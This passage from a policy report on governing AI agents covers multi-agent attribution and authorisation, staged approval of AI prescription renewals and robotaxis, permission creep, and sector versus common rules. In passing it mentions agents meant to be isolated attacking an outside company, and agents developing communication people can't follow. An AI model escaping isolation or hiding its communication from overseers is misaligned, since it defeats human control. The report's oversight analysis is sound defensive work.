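Six interviews can't show how common these problems are. The officials had all taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they may have been more interested in new technology than their colleagues, and more impatient with people who slowed it down. They also described the oversight of digital projects in general, so the conclusion that agents will make the problems worse is mainly the researchers' inference, though a plausible one. Officials who had worked in teams with governance specialists reported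 smoother projects, though these weren't necessarily safer.

### Agents that meet other organisations' agents

A caseworker can stop her own office's agent, but she may have no control over an agent at another organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written for the Australian government and published in August, distinguish three kinds of deployment by how much governance the interacting agents have in common. A hospital's purchasing agent could work in any of them:

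| Invented example | One organisation | Several organisations with shared rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the agent deal with? | the hospital's own stock agent | suppliers' agents in a marketplace | any seller's agent |
| Why trust the other agent? | the hospital deployed it | the marketplace admitted it | only if the hospital can verify its claims |
| Who can stop the other agent? | the hospital | its owner or the marketplace | its owner, if anyone can find them |
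| Who has the records? | the hospital | the hospital, the supplier and perhaps the marketplace | each side has only its own |

Reid and colleagues examine four practices that become progressively harder, including attribution and authorisation. Attribution means identifying which agent, and which person or organisation behind it, caused an outcome. If a hospital receives 10,000 boxes of gloves instead of 1,000, it may need the supplier's log to find out which agent changed the quantity. Authorisation means keeping each agent within its mandate. The hospital can limit its own agent to $5,000 an order, but it also has to limit any agents that agent creates.

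Oversight becomes harder because there are more messages to read, and the agents may develop ways of communicating that people can't follow. To evaluate whether agents are fit for their purpose, the hospital can test its purchasing and stock agents together before using them, but it can't do this with a seller's agent that it hasn't dealt with before, or with one that the seller replaces overnight.

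Some methods for managing employees can also be applied to AI agents. An organisation can require one agent to propose a payment and another to approve it, as many already do with people. But the two agents might be copies of one model and miss the same errors. Dismissal and legal liability also don't deter an agent as they might an employee, so Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent.

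The framework is more useful for finding gaps than for predicting how often agents will fail. Its account of current practice comes from consultations with a selection of companies. Those companies rarely connected agents across business functions on purpose, so they had little experience with more complicated arrangements.

An organisation can end up in a more open setting without choosing to, though Reid and colleagues treat the move as a choice it makes when it deploys an agent. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so their developer had not chosen to let them deal with an outside company. An organisation can also meet unknown agents without deploying any on the internet. Reid and colleagues note that consumers' agents are starting to use customer services built for people. A shop that relies on customers getting tired of asking for a bigger refund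 may find that an agent asks 500 times.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Few tests can show in advance how an agent will behave in every situation, so regulators can grant permission in stages. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The system asks the patient questions and either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. Under the terms announced then, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor reviewing each one.

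Counting each class separately is sensible, because a clean record with cholesterol tablets is weak evidence about blood thinners. But 250 cases is a small sample. If one renewal in 200 were wrong, doctors who recognised every error would still have a 29 percent chance of finding none in the first 250.

Continued sampling would help doctors notice if the system became worse after an update. If the system later handled 10,000 renewals a month in a class, doctors could check a random 5 percent, or 500 cases. At the same error rate, they would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one error each month. However, the other 9,500 patients would receive their medicine without this check, so sampling suits errors that someone can correct before they do much harm.

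The doctors' review can also miss mistakes that the doctor and the system share. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, both the system and the doctor may approve a dangerous combination, and their agreement would count as a success. Comparing a sample of renewals with pharmacy records and later hospital visits would be slower, but it could reveal such mistakes.

The same problem can affect any condition for moving to the next stage. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* gives the example of a customer-service bot that handles 90 percent of disputes without passing them to a person, but customers call back three days later because it hasn't solved their problem. If a bank treated the 90 percent figure as success and expanded the bot, it would be expanding a service that didn't work.

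Since 2022, American law has let medical device manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a plan that lists future changes to a device and how the company will test them. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Setting the test and the passing score in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. A change outside the plan, such as a new intended use, may still need a new review.

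### Robotaxi permits in California

California divides permission for robotaxis between two regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company can test or deploy its cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it can carry passengers. The Commission has separate pilot and deployment programmes, and each distinguishes cars with a safety driver from cars without one. Companies can charge fares only in the deployment programme.

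A later stage can add duties as well as freedoms. Companies in the deployment programme, for example, must publicly disclose their operational design domain, the places and conditions in which their cars are meant to drive. In its January 2026 filing, Waymo opposed extending this duty to the pilot programme because the DMV already publishes a description of each company's domain.

Regulators must also be able to withdraw permission. In August 2023, the Commission let the robotaxi company Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than three months later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Staged expansion therefore depends on honest reporting as well as good performance, since a company that wants the next permit has a reason to play down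 problems.

Waymo argues that some requirements from the pilot stage should lapse. One is the 30-day attestation, a statement the Commission introduced so that a fleet would gain experience on California's roads before carrying passengers. The Commission asked whether companies should submit a new attestation when they make certain changes, such as starting to use freeways. Waymo replied that established companies already have the experience it was meant to ensure.

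Waymo also wants companies that have held a driverless deployment permit for at least three years to submit data once a year instead of every quarter. Its proposal would no longer require yearly renewal of some exemptions from rules written for ordinary vehicles, unless the company's cars or operations change enough to undermine the original reasons for the exemption.

This last proposal contains a sensible principle, that a duty should last as long as the reason for it. A company shouldn't have to prove every year that its cars still have no driver's seat, if that is why it received an exemption. But the principle also supports adding conditions. Years of driving on city streets don't give a company experience of freeways, where cars drive much faster, so the Commission would have a reason to ask for new evidence before the company's cars start driving there.

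Annual reporting would also delay the discovery of new problems, since a fault that began in January might not appear in the regulator's routine data until the following year. Less frequent reports might be reasonable if the company also had to promptly report serious events, sudden changes and major expansions.

Fleet size is harder to fit into this system, because a company can double its fleet without changing where, when or on what roads its cars drive. Yet during the San Francisco power cut, a confirmation step from Waymo's early deployment couldn't cope when many cars needed answers at once. This kind of failure is the main argument for the extra permits that Koopman and Cummings favour for growing fleets.

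Such a permit could require a result from remote assistance without fixing the number of staff. This could address a concern similar to one Waymo has raised about passenger support. Waymo opposes a required response time for that service, arguing that staffing and response times will change as fleets grow and cars learn to solve more problems by themselves. Suppose a company with 900 cars must show that it can answer requests from a third of them within ten minutes. If each answer takes 30 seconds, it needs 15 assistants for those 300 requests, in addition to those handling ordinary requests. With 1,800 cars, it would need 30 assistants, or software that halves the number of requests. The company could choose either option, but it would have to pass a drill before adding the cars.

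A new group of users could also require new conditions. Waymo asked the Commission to prioritise authorising rides for unaccompanied passengers aged 14 to 17. The cars and streets would be the same, but a 14-year-old may respond differently from an adult when a car stops in the wrong place. The Commission asked whether companies should submit an outline of their training for staff who deal with minors. Waymo considers this unnecessary because the Commission's staff can already request such information.

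### When a pilot grows without a decision

Companies can also loosen an agent's permissions without going through any stages. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in financial services. A company introduces an agent to support people's decisions, then gradually drops some confirmations and raises the limits on what the agent can do alone. Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system, but the company still governs it as a cautious pilot. The paper quotes Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* to make the point that no one decided to give the agent this authority.

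Each step can look small compared with the one before. Suppose the shop's refund agent starts with 40 refunds a day of up to $50 each without approval, so it can pay out at most $2,000 a day. Every three months, the shop doubles both the number of refunds and the limit because the last three months went well. After a year, the agent can make 640 refunds of up to $800 each, or $512,000 a day. The possible daily loss is 256 times what it was when the shop approved the pilot, although each change only quadrupled it.

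A review that compares each quarter with the last would miss this, so the shop should compare the agent's current authority with what it had at its last full review. If the shop required a new review whenever the possible daily loss reached ten times the approved amount, the second increase would trigger one. Similar triggers could cover new tools, new groups of users and longer tasks. Joshi and colleagues suggest writing the agent's limits into a policy that separate software enforces, so that raising a limit is a recorded change that somebody must authorise.

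Users can cause the same problem. Half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, some of them very broad. An employer that approved the tool expecting its developers to confirm each command may not know that they no longer do. It could find out by reviewing the permissions its developers have set, as well as the written policy.

Joshi and colleagues call this gradual loosening one of the dominant ways governance fails in practice, but they rely on Saxena's article and don't count cases. The mechanism is plausible, and reviews triggered by events, like those in the German agencies, would be especially likely to miss it. There is no good estimate of how many companies it affects.

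Loosening some human checks is also justified. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should know what risk each human check is meant to reduce and whether it does. If reviewers have examined 10,000 routine document requests and improved none of them, the bank might move them to reviewing large payments. But it should first plant some harmful requests to help determine whether the reviewers had nothing to find or had stopped reading. Pan also recommends revisiting the checks whenever an agent takes on new tasks.

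### Common rules or sector rules

The American footnote on agentic AI shows that a sector's rules can fail to cover an agent, and gaps can also open between sectors. Suppose a pharmacy chain's agent renews a prescription, bills an insurer and offers the patient a loan for the rest. A health regulator may examine the prescription and a financial regulator the loan, but perhaps neither checks whether the agent uses the patient's diagnosis to set the interest rate. A common rule for all agents could assign someone to check the whole task.

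Common rules would also make results easier to compare. If a bank counts a harmful action as caught when a reviewer questions it, but a hospital counts it only when the reviewer stops it, their catch rates don't measure the same thing. The Responsible AI Institute argues that without shared ways to classify risks and match them with controls, each financial company has to improvise. That may work within one pilot, but not across a connected financial system. The institute lists itself among the organisations that should help build the standards, so it has an interest in the outcome.

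The possible savings depend on how much evidence can be shared. Suppose a vendor sells an agent in 20 combinations of country and sector, and a full set of tests costs $1 million for each. Separate testing would cost $20 million. If 60 percent of the work were the same everywhere and had to be done only once, the total would fall to $8.6 million. If only 10 percent were the same, it would still be $18.1 million. Tests of whether the agent's log is complete might be reusable everywhere, but tests of whether a reviewer can recognise a harmful action probably would not be, because the results depend on the reviewer and the task.

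The main argument for sector rules is that existing regulators know their sectors. A medical regulator knows which mistakes are hard to detect or reverse, and already has authority over hospitals or manufacturers. Sector rules can also change separately. By contrast, when the EU postponed the high-risk duties, it did so for all eight listed areas, even if some were ready sooner. If a common rule contains a mistaken assumption about agents, the mistake affects every sector.

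Regulators could instead set common aims and let each sector decide how to meet them. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase asks for descriptions of good practice that are concrete enough to use but don't prescribe particular technology. It suggests, for example, that an agent's actions should be traceable to that agent. A large bank has its own reasons to want flexibility, but this approach suits sectors that need different records. A shop might need only a log of refunds, while a hospital would need to record which patient received which medicine.

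For example, all three organisations could aim to ensure that someone who can recognise a harmful action is able to stop it while it is still reversible. The shop could check refunds afterwards, because it can correct them. The pharmacy would have to check the insulin's temperature record before returning the vial to stock, and the bank might hold large loans for an hour so that an employee can examine them. Each design would serve the shared aim, but copying it to the other two organisations would cause problems.

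Almost any organisation can claim to meet common aims. MAS asks for "proportionate" controls, and a bank that wants to save money may interpret that loosely. A regulator could require each organisation to plant harmful actions and publish the share it stops, along with the number of tests and how often its reviewers see a planted case. Even then, stopping 80 percent of obvious frauds may be less impressive than stopping 50 percent of subtle ones, so the regulator would have to write the planted cases itself, or at least inspect them.
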